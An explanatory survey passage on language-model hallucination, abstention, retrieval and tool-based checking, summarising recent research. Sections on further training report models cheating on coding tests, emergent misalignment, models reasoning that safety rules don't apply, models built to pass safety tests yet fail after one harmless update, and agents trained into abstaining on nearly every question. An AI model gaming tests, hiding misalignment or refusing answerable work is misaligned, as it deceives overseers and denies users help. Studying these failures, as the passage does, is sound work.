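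Ideally a model would abstain on anything after its cutoff, but to do that it must detect roughly where its knowledge ends. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,226 dated facts about the US economy. Models picked a value and a label such as "I know this value" or "I do not know this value". Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021, although its developer gives December 2023 as the cutoff. The model kept choosing "I know" labels until early 2023, about seven quarters too long.

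GPT-5 had the opposite problem. It got 76% right on a subset of facts where simple guessing strategies fail, but chose an "I know" label for only 38% of all facts. When it chose "I do not know", it was still right 61% of the time, compared with about 27% by chance.

Confidence is also a poor guide to whether an answer is out of date. When asked who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, Llama-2-7B-Chat names Tuchel, a former coach, instead of Luis Enrique. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) tested ways to detect such answers in six open models. Methods based on uncertainty or on internal signs of correctness had an AUROC (the chance of ranking a changed fact as more suspect than an unchanged one) of 0.49 to 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing. A confidence threshold of the kind Che and colleagues propose would therefore probably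 withhold outdated answers about as often as current ones.

Elbadry and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations, with labels for which facts had changed, and it did much better, scoring 0.83 to 0.95. The models therefore contain some of the information needed for a warning, but rewarding calibrated confidence may not teach them to express it. The test covered only four kinds of fact: heads of government, coaches, company chairs and owners.

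Some answers are out of date from the start. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested models on 18 recurring facts, such as the host city of the most recent Summer Olympics. Base models gave the answer that was current at their cutoff only 4% of the time, gave a real but older answer 81% of the time, and never declined to answer. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), models with higher accuracy tended to be worse at abstaining on questions about events after their cutoff. Updating a document index can correct an outdated answer without changing the weights, provided the model uses the document.

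### New subjects, languages and tasks

Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Silence Is Golden*, trained small Qwen models to reply "No Answer" when a passage does not settle a question about dates. Reinforcement learning produced more correct abstentions than supervised fine-tuning on the easier date questions. The researchers then tested the models on SQuAD, a set of reading questions on general subjects. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B declined 1,266 of the 1,531 unanswerable SQuAD questions, but also 1,047 answerable ones. After reinforcement learning on the easier date questions, it declined 11 of the unanswerable questions.

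The reward probably explains much of this. A correct answer earned up to 2 points and a correct abstention earned 1, and only 12.4% of the easier training questions were unanswerable. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, the model abstained on everything. Supervised fine-tuning carried over better, at least for the larger Qwen2.5-7B. Its correct refusals on SQuAD rose from 193 to 1,062, and its mistaken refusals rose from 19 to 330.

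Hallucination rates also vary by language. Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, compared five models in English, Danish, German and Icelandic. Rates were consistently higher in languages with less training text, particularly Icelandic, where up to 60% of answers from the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, contained at least one hallucination. The study used trained classifiers to detect hallucinations, and these may also be less accurate in Icelandic, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

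In agent tasks, a model uses tools and acts over many steps. Small error rates add up even when conditions stay the same. A 1% chance of a mistake at each of 50 independent steps gives a 39% chance of at least one mistake. Good behaviour in conversation also may not carry over to agent tasks. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which ordinary RLHF fixed a misaligned model's behaviour in chat tests but not in agent tasks.

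Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b to follow a written constitution that included a rule against gaming evaluations. The trained model cheated less than the original on short text tasks whose prompts revealed how the grading worked. But it cheated about as often as the original on software tasks where the tests contradicted the instructions, which made it impossible to pass without cheating.

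### Further training

Reinforcement fine-tuning on problems with checkable answers makes models better at mathematics, but it can also make them less likely to say they don't know. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four open models on about 40,000 competition problems. A right answer earned 1 point and anything else, including "I don't know", earned 0. Afterwards they gave the models problems with no answer, for example because a necessary number was missing. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of one such set before training and 8% after. Refusal rates fell for all four models, in some cases by more than 80%. *AbstentionBench* also found that this stage of training reduced abstention in Tülu, a family of open models.

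Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task can change its behaviour on unrelated tasks. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began to endorse harming people in its answers to unrelated questions. They called this effect emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o and tested 12 open models, comparing training on insecure code with training on secure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion weights, showed the effect in both training runs. Three others showed it in one.

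The broad misbehaviour also appeared late in training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40 and had not yet shown significant misalignment. In five of the seven runs where the problem appeared, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned. Developers can benefit from this only if they test for behaviour unrelated to the task they are training.

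*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) offers a partial explanation, based on a single model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Before any harmful training, Nadaf located directions in the model's activations that distinguish a reckless speaker from a cautious one, and found that they were largely shared across four unrelated subjects. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning on bad data cut broad misalignment from 27.7% of answers to zero, but also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. Adding them to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. It seems that narrow training can strengthen a reckless manner that the model could already produce.

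A reward that directly opposes earlier training is a harder test. Khursheed and colleagues rewarded models for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. The original gpt-oss-20b went from 8% harmful answers to 82% in 60 training steps. The models that had learned the constitution reached 60% in the same time and roughly matched the original by step 120. In 92% of their harmful answers, they reasoned that the rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the original model. Some of the earlier training survived. For example, lying barely rose compared with the original model.

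In January 2026, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues proved in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that tests of behaviour alone cannot guarantee that a model will stay aligned after further training. They call a model aligned if it never gives any of the answers in a list of forbidden question-and-answer pairs, and robust if it remains aligned after one training step of any size on a given set of data. Under mild conditions, no amount of questioning can certify that an aligned model is robust, even when the new data are harmless.

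The proof relies on different weights being able to produce identical outputs. For example, a tiny network could multiply its input by two weights in turn. One version has weights 1 and 1, the other 10 and 0.1, and both return the input unchanged. A training step changes each weight in proportion to the other. If it adds to each weight 0.1 times the other, the first version now multiplies its input by 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21, and the second by 10.01 × 1.1, or about 11. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the earlier outputs. Bakman and colleagues use the same method with matrices to choose weights that produce a forbidden answer after the update. The number of forbidden answers that can be concealed this way can grow in proportion to the network's number of hidden weights.

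They also built language models that passed standard tests of privacy, safety and honesty and then failed after a single harmless update. They deliberately trained the models to do this, so the experiment shows that such models can exist but not how often ordinary training produces them. The proof does not rule out detecting such models by inspecting their weights or by testing again after every update. Retesting is harder when customers fine-tune a model themselves, a problem that looking up the output in an outside list does not have.

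### Safe answers without recognising unsafe ones

One possible reason for these failures is that training can teach a model how to respond without teaching it why. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (May 2026), using two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They collected the models' answers to prompts designed to elicit harmful content, and a separate model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, labelled each answer safe or unsafe. They then trained the models to answer safely, first on demonstrations and then with reinforcement learning.

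The share of unsafe answers fell at each stage of training. The researchers also showed the models the written safety rules and the collected answers and asked which answers were safe. They scored the verdicts with F1, which combines the share of unsafe answers a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. The Llama model's score got worse at each stage, while the Qwen model's stayed close to random guessing. "Unsafe" means whatever Llama-Guard labelled unsafe, and that model makes mistakes. Even so, a developer should not assume that a model with safe answers can also check answers for safety.

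Training in the other direction worked better. Zhang and colleagues trained models only to judge their own answers, using about 6,000 examples of a stronger model's reasoning and verdicts. The models' answers also became safer, including against kinds of attack that were not in the training data.

### When training carries over

An external check needs a source of correct answers, which many outputs lack. No one can look up in a list whether medical advice is suitably cautious, or whether an answer expresses the right amount of doubt. A trained habit still operates in these cases. It also requires no extra computation to check each query, only one-off training, which took about 150 GPU-hours for each of the larger models that Song and colleagues trained.

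Models trained to be cautious on one subject can also become more cautious on subjects absent from training. Song and colleagues repeated their reinforcement fine-tuning after replacing 10% of the maths problems with unanswerable versions and rewarding "I don't know" on those. They also tested the models on unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. Each cell below gives the result of ordinary fine-tuning, followed by the result with the unanswerable problems included.

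| Model | Refusals, unanswerable maths | Refusals, unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy, solvable school maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% |

The jump on factual questions is striking because all the training problems were mathematical. However, the answerable test questions were all mathematical too, so the results do not show whether the models also began to refuse factual questions they could have answered, as Qwen2.5-7B did more often in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. The smallest model did not refuse reliably until the training mixture contained 30% unanswerable problems.

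*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) reports a more modest result for a method that trains models to use a fallback when they are uncertain. The average F1 score for abstaining on tasks outside the training distribution ranged from 0.472 to 0.677, depending on a training setting. An ordinary chat model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, scored 0.590, so the training helped only at some settings.

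The broadest evidence comes from *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026). The researchers replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with health conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and caution, then compared it with a model that had the same amount of training on the usual data alone. The health-trained model did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, and its average score across all 19 was 11.3 percentage points higher. Its score for avoiding reward hacking on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400, and for avoiding deception in its written reasoning from 0.595 to 0.663.

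A second version, with conversations from twelve fields, did better on 44 of 53 tests. When the team kept those conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, the gains disappeared, so the original reward seems to have caused them. Refusals in everyday chats rose from 1.5% to 2.7%, but this does not explain the gains, because the trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 tests where neither model refused. The average gain was 9.1 points over all 53 tests but only 3.6 on the 16 that used real usage data, which suggests that the benchmarks overstate the practical benefit.

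Jagadeesh and colleagues also took a model that had been through this training and fine-tuned it to give bad medical advice. Its score on a general test of misalignment fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that had not been through reinforcement learning. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, the two models' scores fell by similar amounts, 0.31 and 0.35. The smaller drop on the general test is encouraging, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from rewarding good traits and how much from reinforcement learning in general.

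## Retrieval: giving the model documents to answer from

Retrieval lets a model answer from documents instead of from memory. When a user asks a question, a program searches a collection for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. The model then uses them to write its answer. Chatbots with web search work this way, as do many company assistants that answer from internal files. The technique is also called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

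### From question to cited answer

The system first needs an index, a searchable record of the collection. Developers often build one by cutting each document into short passages and using a small model to turn each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages about similar things get similar lists.

When a question arrives, the language model usually rewrites it as a search query, and the small model turns the query into an embedding q. The system then compares q with the embedding d of each passage, often by cosine similarity:

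similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Here q · d means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results, and |q| and |d| are the lists' lengths as vectors. With two-number lists, the query (1, 2) would have a similarity of 1 with the passage (2, 4), which points in the same direction, and 0 with (2, −1), which is at right angles to it. The system ranks the passages and puts the top few in the prompt. Web search engines also match words directly. The model then writes its answer, often with a citation after each claim. A search agent, a model that can use a search tool repeatedly, may read the results and search again before it answers.

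Retrieval is only a partial external check because the documents come from outside the model, but the model still writes the query, interprets the passages and determines whether the answer follows them. It can cite the right page and still make a claim that the page does not support.

For retrieval to be a full check, the system has to open the source cited for each claim and test whether it supports the claim. If it doesn't, the system can remove the claim or search again. This enforces the rule that every claim has a source that supports it, but leaves a specification gap because sources can be wrong. The check also doesn't cover claims without a citation. Deciding whether a source supports a claim takes judgement, so large systems usually give the job to another model, which makes its own mistakes.

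### Four ways to fail

A search may find nothing relevant, or find a passage on the right subject that doesn't answer the question. Even if the search finds the right passage, the model may misread it, or ignore it and answer from memory.

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, studied these failures in six chatbots with web search. Every day from 9 to 22 February 2026, they generated multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC News stories in six languages, 2,100 questions in all. Each question had five options and asked for a detail such as a number, a place or a quotation. The events were too recent for the models to have learned about them in training. Four of the chatbots got more than 90% right, led by Gemini 3 Flash with 95.6%. GPT-5 got 85.0%. When the researchers removed the options in a later one-day test, accuracy fell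 by 16 to 17 points on average.

Three language models then sorted the wrong answers by cause, deciding each case by majority vote. According to *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, an article about the study, 38.8% of the errors occurred because the chatbot failed to retrieve relevant content, and another 32.7% because it found a relevant source with different details. For example, one question asked how many detainees Iraq had received from Syria so far, and an article from a few days earlier could give a lower total. When the chatbots found a correct source, they almost always gave the right answer.

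A simple model shows how retrieval can dominate the errors even when it usually works. Let r be the chance that the right passage reaches the prompt, u the chance that the model answers correctly when it does, and m the chance that it answers correctly when it doesn't. Then:

accuracy = r × u + (1 − r) × m

Suppose retrieval finds the right passage for 90% of questions (r = 0.9), the model reads that passage correctly 98% of the time (u = 0.98), and it answers wrongly half the time when the passage is missing (m = 0.5). Misreading causes errors on 0.9 × 0.02 = 1.8% of questions, and missing passages cause errors on 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%, so almost three quarters of the errors come from retrieval.

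Instructions strongly affect what a model does when the answer isn't in its documents. In *Calling the AI bluff*, Earn Honest Dollar, an online marketplace for AI agents, gave 16 models web pages and asked for details that were missing from them. Each page also contained a decoy, such as an old price in place of the current one. The models invented 20.2% of the missing details when the prompt told them to leave missing fields empty and not to guess, and 70.7% without that instruction. GPT-5.6 Sol made 6 inventions on 36 pages with the instruction and 30 without it. The marketplace ran the test only once, in September 2026, so small differences between models mean little, but an effect this large is unlikely to be chance.

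Long documents make it harder to be sure that something is missing. Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench* asked models 204 questions, each about a figure that did not exist in the target document. In the August 2026 results, GPT-5.5 handled 98.1% correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 handled 81.4%. Claude Fable 5, working as an agent, handled all of them correctly.

Testers have to remove the search step to measure misreading on its own. Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, does this by giving each model an article and asking for a summary. A trained classifier scores the summary from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Vectara also publishes how often each model produces a summary, because a refusal doesn't count against the model's hallucination rate. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, a 2025 Vectara paper, adds a second judge that compares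 answers with human-labelled hallucinations, because existing detectors were not accurate enough.

Reliance on memory is the hardest of the four failures to detect from outside, because an answer from memory can also include citations. The news aggregator PulseAugur's *GPT-5.4* page summarises research from 2026 in which search agents, including GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6, often used the web to confirm what they had learned in training. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, and reports in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* that they sometimes presented outdated information as current. Such an error could come from the model's memory or from an old web page, and the answer alone doesn't show which.

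The user's question can also mislead the search. Suzgun and colleagues changed one fact in some of their questions, as a user might by misremembering a name, and added an option to say there was not enough information to answer. Accuracy fell to between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4). The most vulnerable chatbot built its answer on the false fact 64% of the time. The chatbot that spotted the most false premises (80%) came second in accuracy to one that spotted 59% but was better at retrieval.

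### HalluHard: checking every citation

Short questions with one agreed answer have become easy for models with web access. GPT-5 with thinking and search gets 95.1% on SimpleQA, a set of such questions. On FActScore, an older test of longer factual answers, OpenAI measured an error rate of 3.7% for the same model without browsing and 1.0% with browsing.

Models do much worse when they have to give detailed answers on specialised subjects and cite a source for each claim. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) contains 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Of the legal questions, 200 come from a Stanford study of AI legal research tools (Magesh and colleagues, 2025). Half of the questions on research papers are based on papers with 5 to 30 citations, and half on papers with more than 1,000.

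Each conversation has three turns. The tested model answers an opening question and then two follow-ups. A second model, playing the user, writes each follow-up after reading the conversation so far. Every question includes an instruction to support factual claims with citations in the text.

For law, research and medicine, the judging works claim by claim:

1. A model extracts claims that come with a citation, and the researchers sample five per answer.
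2. Another model searches for evidence on each claim, in up to five rounds, and decides when it has enough.
3. The program downloads the most promising sources in full, including PDFs, and picks out about 1,500 words of relevant text.
4. A judge model decides whether the cited work exists as described and whether it supports the claim. If either test fails, the claim counts as a hallucination.

If the judge can't decide, the claim goes to a model that can search the web itself. To limit costs, the researchers used 100 opening questions in each of these three fields, which gives up to 1,500 claims per field and model. Programming answers rarely cite sources, so a judge with web access instead checks all 200 programming conversations for invented packages, functions and arguments. If an answer contains one such error, the whole answer counts as a hallucination.

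These are the hallucination rates with and without web search for the two models that the researchers tested both ways:

| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

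The averages are hard to interpret because they combine two kinds of rate. In programming, 29.0% is a share of whole answers. In the other fields, the rates are shares of single claims, and each answer contains several. If 30% of claims fail independently, the chance that all five sampled claims in an answer hold up is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Errors probably cluster in the worse answers, so the real share of answers in which all five hold up is likely higher than 17%.

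A true statement with a wrong citation also fails the test, so a high rate doesn't mean that most of the claims were false. A model without search has to recall its citations from memory, so some of the improvement from search must come from better citations for things the model already had right.

In two cases, search seemed to raise the hallucination rate slightly. For GPT-5.2 Thinking in law, the difference was only 2.1 points. Without search, that model's rate in law was 28.8%, 33.5% and 25.7% at low, medium and high reasoning effort, so a difference of 2 points could easily be noise. It's safer to conclude that search did not help the model with legal questions than that it did harm.

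### Invented sources and real ones that don't support the claim

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also report how often each test failed. Since a claim counts as a hallucination if it fails either one, subtracting the share with a bad reference from the total leaves the share with a real reference that does not support the claim:

| Research questions | Reference invented or wrong | Real reference, no support | Total |
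|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| With search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| With search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |

For GPT-5.2 Thinking, search removed most of the bad references but hardly changed the share of claims whose source was real but didn't support them. A reader who only checked whether the cited papers exist would see a great improvement, even though almost half of all claims still lacked support.

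Search mostly removes errors that a simple lookup, like the one Free Law Project offers for court cases, would have caught anyway. When the two are combined, the lookup can therefore catch a much smaller share of the remaining errors. A perfect lookup could catch every bad reference, but these account for only 12% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's errors with search, compared with 37% without it. For Opus 4.5, search reduces the share from 46% to 24%.

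Fan and colleagues suggest that file formats are part of the problem. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the tested models could not open from the links they found. GPT-5.2 Thinking cited more research papers, while Opus 4.5 cited more encyclopedic sources, which are easier to read on the web. A model that retrieves only a paper's title and summary has to fill in the details from memory. If this explanation is right, giving models a way to read PDFs would help more than further training.

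The judge has limits too. Two postgraduate students spent about ten hours checking just over 120 claims from ten research answers. They agreed with each other on whether the source supported the claim 92.5% of the time, and the judge agreed with their joint verdict 87.9% of the time. On whether the reference was correct, the judge agreed with them 97.0% of the time. SAFE, an earlier judge that reads only the snippets in search results, agreed with them on support 81.8% of the time. We cannot use these figures to calculate residual error, because that requires s (the share of errors caught) and f (the share of correct outputs rejected), and the figures do not separate missed errors from false alarms. But if people and the judge disagree on about one claim in eight, a system that deletes every claim the judge rejects will probably delete some good ones.

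In the fields with citations, hallucination rates also rose from turn to turn in a conversation, and 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in the first answer appeared again later. The model's earlier answers are part of its prompt, so it uses them much like retrieved documents, although nobody has checked them. In programming, the rate fell over the conversation, perhaps because the follow-up questions became narrower.

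Fan and colleagues also compared obscure facts with invented ones, using 350 short questions. Models often declined to answer about works of art and papers that did not exist, but guessed more about real, obscure ones. One explanation is that the training data contained enough about the real ones to suggest an answer, but not enough for the model to get it right. A search could add the most for these obscure facts, but there are also the fewest pages about them to find.

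Both models tested with search are now about a year old, and newer ones probably have lower rates. Within each model family tested, the more capable models hallucinated less. The difference between bad references and unsupported claims will probably outlast the exact numbers, because a system can confirm that a paper exists from a single search result but has to read the paper to confirm its findings.

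### New facts, other languages

Retrieval copes well with new facts, because a document added to the index is available to the model immediately. In the BBC study, accuracy on that day's news was 89% to 97% with search and 51% to 61% without it. (Guessing at random among five options would give 20%.)

This works only if the search finds the new document, which depends on the language. All six chatbots did worst in Hindi, averaging 79% accuracy against 89% to 91% in the other languages. The models wrote fluent Hindi and reasoned well in it, but when answering Hindi questions they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and the English pages gave different details from the local reports. More training in Hindi would do little to fix this if the search engine still returned English pages.

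The BBC is also close to a best case for retrieval because search engines index its sites thoroughly. Suzgun and colleagues expect lower accuracy for less prominent outlets. Some AI companies may have better access to BBC pages than others, which could explain part of the difference between chatbots, independent of how well they search.

How much search helps also depends on the subject. In HalluHard, search cut Opus 4.5's hallucination rate by more than 50 percentage points in research and medicine but by only 12 in law. A developer who measured the benefit on medical questions would have badly overestimated it for legal ones.

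### Who can write to the documents

Anyone who can write to an indexed source can influence the answers that draw on it. On the open web, that means almost everyone. In a company's internal files, it could mean any employee, or an outsider whose emails the system indexes.

A citation check gives little protection against a page planted to support a false claim, because the page does support it. The model reads the page correctly and its answer passes the check, but the answer is false. This is oracle poisoning, and it requires no attack on the model. Retrieved text can also contain hidden instructions to the model, which is a separate danger.

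Ordinary searches sometimes return malicious pages. *Every Major Search API Fed AI Coding Agents Malicious Content, Benchmark Finds* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test by AIR Research Lab, which belongs to a security company. The lab sent eight search services 4,719 real queries from coding agents about everyday tasks, either fixing errors or choosing software libraries. Every service returned content already known to be malicious, in 0.8% to 2.2% of searches. The test did not measure whether an agent would have acted on that content.

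One defence is to search only curated sources, where a known group controls what goes in. A court's own website or a hospital's approved guidelines are much harder to tamper with than the open web. But a small collection will lack the answer to many questions, and the system then has to decline to answer or search elsewhere.

Another is to accept a claim only if independent sources agree on it. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of corrupting any one source. If the system takes a majority vote among three, the attacker has to corrupt at least two, and the chance of that is:

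3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.7%

The calculation depends on the sources being independent. Someone who can publish one false page can often publish ten, and honest websites copy from each other, so ten pages may all repeat one source's false claim. A system should therefore count separate owners and origins, which is hard to do automatically. The rule also blocks true claims that only one outlet has reported, which would probably affect local news in Hindi more than American politics.

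### Search agents that abstain

When the search fails, the agent should admit that it has no answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only correct answers, discourages this.

A small reward for abstaining, the obvious remedy, can lead a model to abstain on almost every question. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained search agents with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed amount for abstaining. When they trained a model without first showing it examples of good searches, a reward of only 0.05 for abstaining led it to abstain on 99.9% of questions. Abstaining is much easier to learn than searching because it takes one step instead of many. Che and colleagues produced the same kind of collapse in models without search.

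Their alternative sets a different reward for each question. They first measure p, the share of attempts on which an earlier version of the agent answered that question correctly, and count anything below 0.05 as 0.05. The reward for abstaining is then:

r = 1 − p^γ

The constant γ, called the "courage" factor, is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.2, the reward r for abstaining is 0.37 on a question that the earlier agent got right 10% of the time, 0.13 if it was right 50% of the time and 0.02 if it was right 90% of the time. An agent with a chance c of being right gets an average reward of c for answering, so it does better to answer than to abstain whenever c is above r. On the first of these questions, it should answer only if its chance of being right has risen from 10% to more than 37%.

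A second adjustment prevents a collapse by changing the reward for abstaining. The reward falls, to as low as −1, if the agent abstains more often across a batch of questions than expected from the values of p, and rises if it abstains too rarely.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,000 examples of searches by a larger model. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on another 5,000 questions, with Wikipedia as the collection to search. The results below are averages over three test sets whose questions require facts from more than one article.

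| Reward for abstaining | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 1.2% | 43.6% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 27.3% |
| Fixed at 0.6 | 43.8% | 42.1% | 14.1% |
| Set by question, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 27.9% |
| Set by question, γ = 1 | 45.8% | 38.3% | 15.9% |

Setting the reward separately for each question clearly helps at moderate levels of caution. The second and fourth agents give wrong answers about equally often, but the fourth's rate of right answers is four points higher. Compared with the agent that had no reward for abstaining, the fourth gives right answers 2.3 points less often and wrong answers 15.7 points less often.

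The researchers chose γ = 0.2 because it gave the best F1 score, which here combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted answers that are correct. That choice suits only some uses. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, as under the 75% confidence threshold of Kalai and colleagues, the agent with γ = 0.2 scores about −31 per 100 questions, compared with about −2 for the agent with γ = 1 and about +2 for the one with a fixed reward of 0.6. The more cautious agents would be better for a medical or legal assistant, and the advantage of setting the reward by question largely disappears.

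This kind of abstention is still an internal fix, even though the evidence is external. The reward depends on how hard each question was for an earlier version of the agent, not on what the search found this time, so an agent could learn to avoid difficult subjects even when the search finds a good source. Zhang and colleagues warn that their method might lead agents to refuse more questions about minority cultures and less common languages, where models already do worse.

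## Checking answers with tools: calculators, tests and proof checkers

A model that answers from retrieved documents still has to determine what they support, but for some questions a program can check the answer. Running code on known inputs shows whether it returns the expected outputs, and a proof checker can test every step of a mathematical argument.

### The loop

The model proposes an answer, and a tool checks it. The tool's verdict is the only external input, and it determines what happens next. For example, a model writes a function to check whether a number is prime, and a test runs it on 9. The function tries dividing only by 2, so it returns "prime" and the test fails. The system adds the failing line to the prompt, and the model writes a new version that also tries larger divisors. If this version passes, the system accepts it; otherwise, the system can send back another error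 or give up.

A calculator fits the loop less neatly because it carries out a step instead of testing one. If a drug's dose is 15 mg per kilogram and the patient weighs 70 kg, the calculator returns 1,050 mg. If the model enters the weight in pounds (154), it returns 2,310 mg, more than twice the correct dose. The calculator guarantees only the arithmetic, so the choice of what to calculate falls into the specification gap.

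### Rereading without a tool

A simpler approach is to have the model check its own work. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) tested this by having GPT-4 answer school maths problems, review its answers for mistakes and then answer again. Its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. When the researchers used the answer key to stop the model from revising correct answers, accuracy rose to 97.5%.

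When a model is already accurate, most of the answers a review could change are right. At 95.5% accuracy, a review that corrected half of the wrong answers would still lower accuracy if it made more than about 2.4% of the right answers wrong.

Training can improve a model's ability to correct itself. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kumar and colleagues reported that a second attempt lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on competition maths from 52.6% to 41.4%. After reinforcement learning on the model's own revisions, a second attempt raised accuracy from 60.0% to 64.4%. Developers used answer keys to set the reward, so the skill came from an external check during training. Today's reasoning models get much of their training from similar rewards. But rereading an answer adds no new information, so a model that has learned a false date can't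 find the right one by looking again.

### How much a pass is worth

A tool can also let a wrong answer through. Let p be the chance that an attempt is right, t the chance that a right attempt passes, and f the chance that a wrong attempt passes. (In the earlier formula for residual error, p was 1 − e and f was 1 − ks. The false-alarm rate, which that section called f, is now 1 − t.)

Of all attempts, a share pt are right and pass, and a share (1 − p)f are wrong and pass. The share of accepted answers that are right is therefore:

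pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

With t = 1, this gives:

| Chance an attempt is right (p) | f = 5% | f = 1% | f = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 50% | 95% | 99% | 100% |
| 20% | 83% | 96% | 100% |
| 1% | 17% | 50% | 100% |

If a model is right just 1% of the time and a test passes one in twenty of its wrong answers, the wrong answers that pass outnumber the right ones by about five to one. Distribution shift can therefore make a pass weaker evidence that an answer is right, even if the tool works exactly as before. When users ask harder questions, the model's share of right answers, p, falls, and a larger share of the answers that pass are wrong. If the test never passes a wrong answer (f = 0), a pass remains just as reliable, and the system produces fewer answers.

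Retrying until an answer passes doesn't raise the share of accepted answers that are right for a given question. Let a = pt + (1 − p)f be the chance that an attempt passes. The probability that the first pass comes on attempt n and is right is (1 − a)^(n − 1) × pt, since n − 1 attempts must fail before a right one passes. Summing over n gives pt/a, the same share as for a single attempt. With p = 1% and f = 5%, retrying raises the chance of getting an accepted answer from 6% to near certainty, but five in six of those answers are wrong.

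When questions vary in difficulty, retrying makes accepted answers less reliable. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 1% of the time on the other half, again with f = 5%. After a single attempt, 94% of the accepted answers are right, because few answers to the hard questions are accepted. The share falls to 88% with up to three attempts per question, and to 58% if the system retries until an answer passes.

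These figures assume that attempts are independent and p is constant, which no longer holds when the model sees error messages. A message can help the model find its mistake, which raises p, but it also reveals what would satisfy the test, which can raise f.

### Proof checkers

In proof checking, f is close to zero. Lean is a programming language for mathematical statements and proofs, and every proof must pass a check by its kernel, a small program. Lean treats a statement as a type, roughly a specification, and a proof as an expression that meets it. For example, a proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of each, and a proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B.

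The kernel works out what each part of the expression proves and compares it with what the surrounding step requires. If a step applies the rule "if n is even, then n² is even" to a proof that n is odd, the types don't match and the kernel rejects the proof.

Only the proof checker's kernel has to be reliable. Models mostly write short commands, which other software expands into the full expression that the kernel checks. A hallucination in the commands or a bug in that software should only produce something the kernel rejects. If the kernel is sound, a model that finds a proof once in a million attempts is therefore slow but not dangerous. The drawback is that the kernel accepts few proofs of the kind people ordinarily write, because it rejects a correct idea with one step missing.

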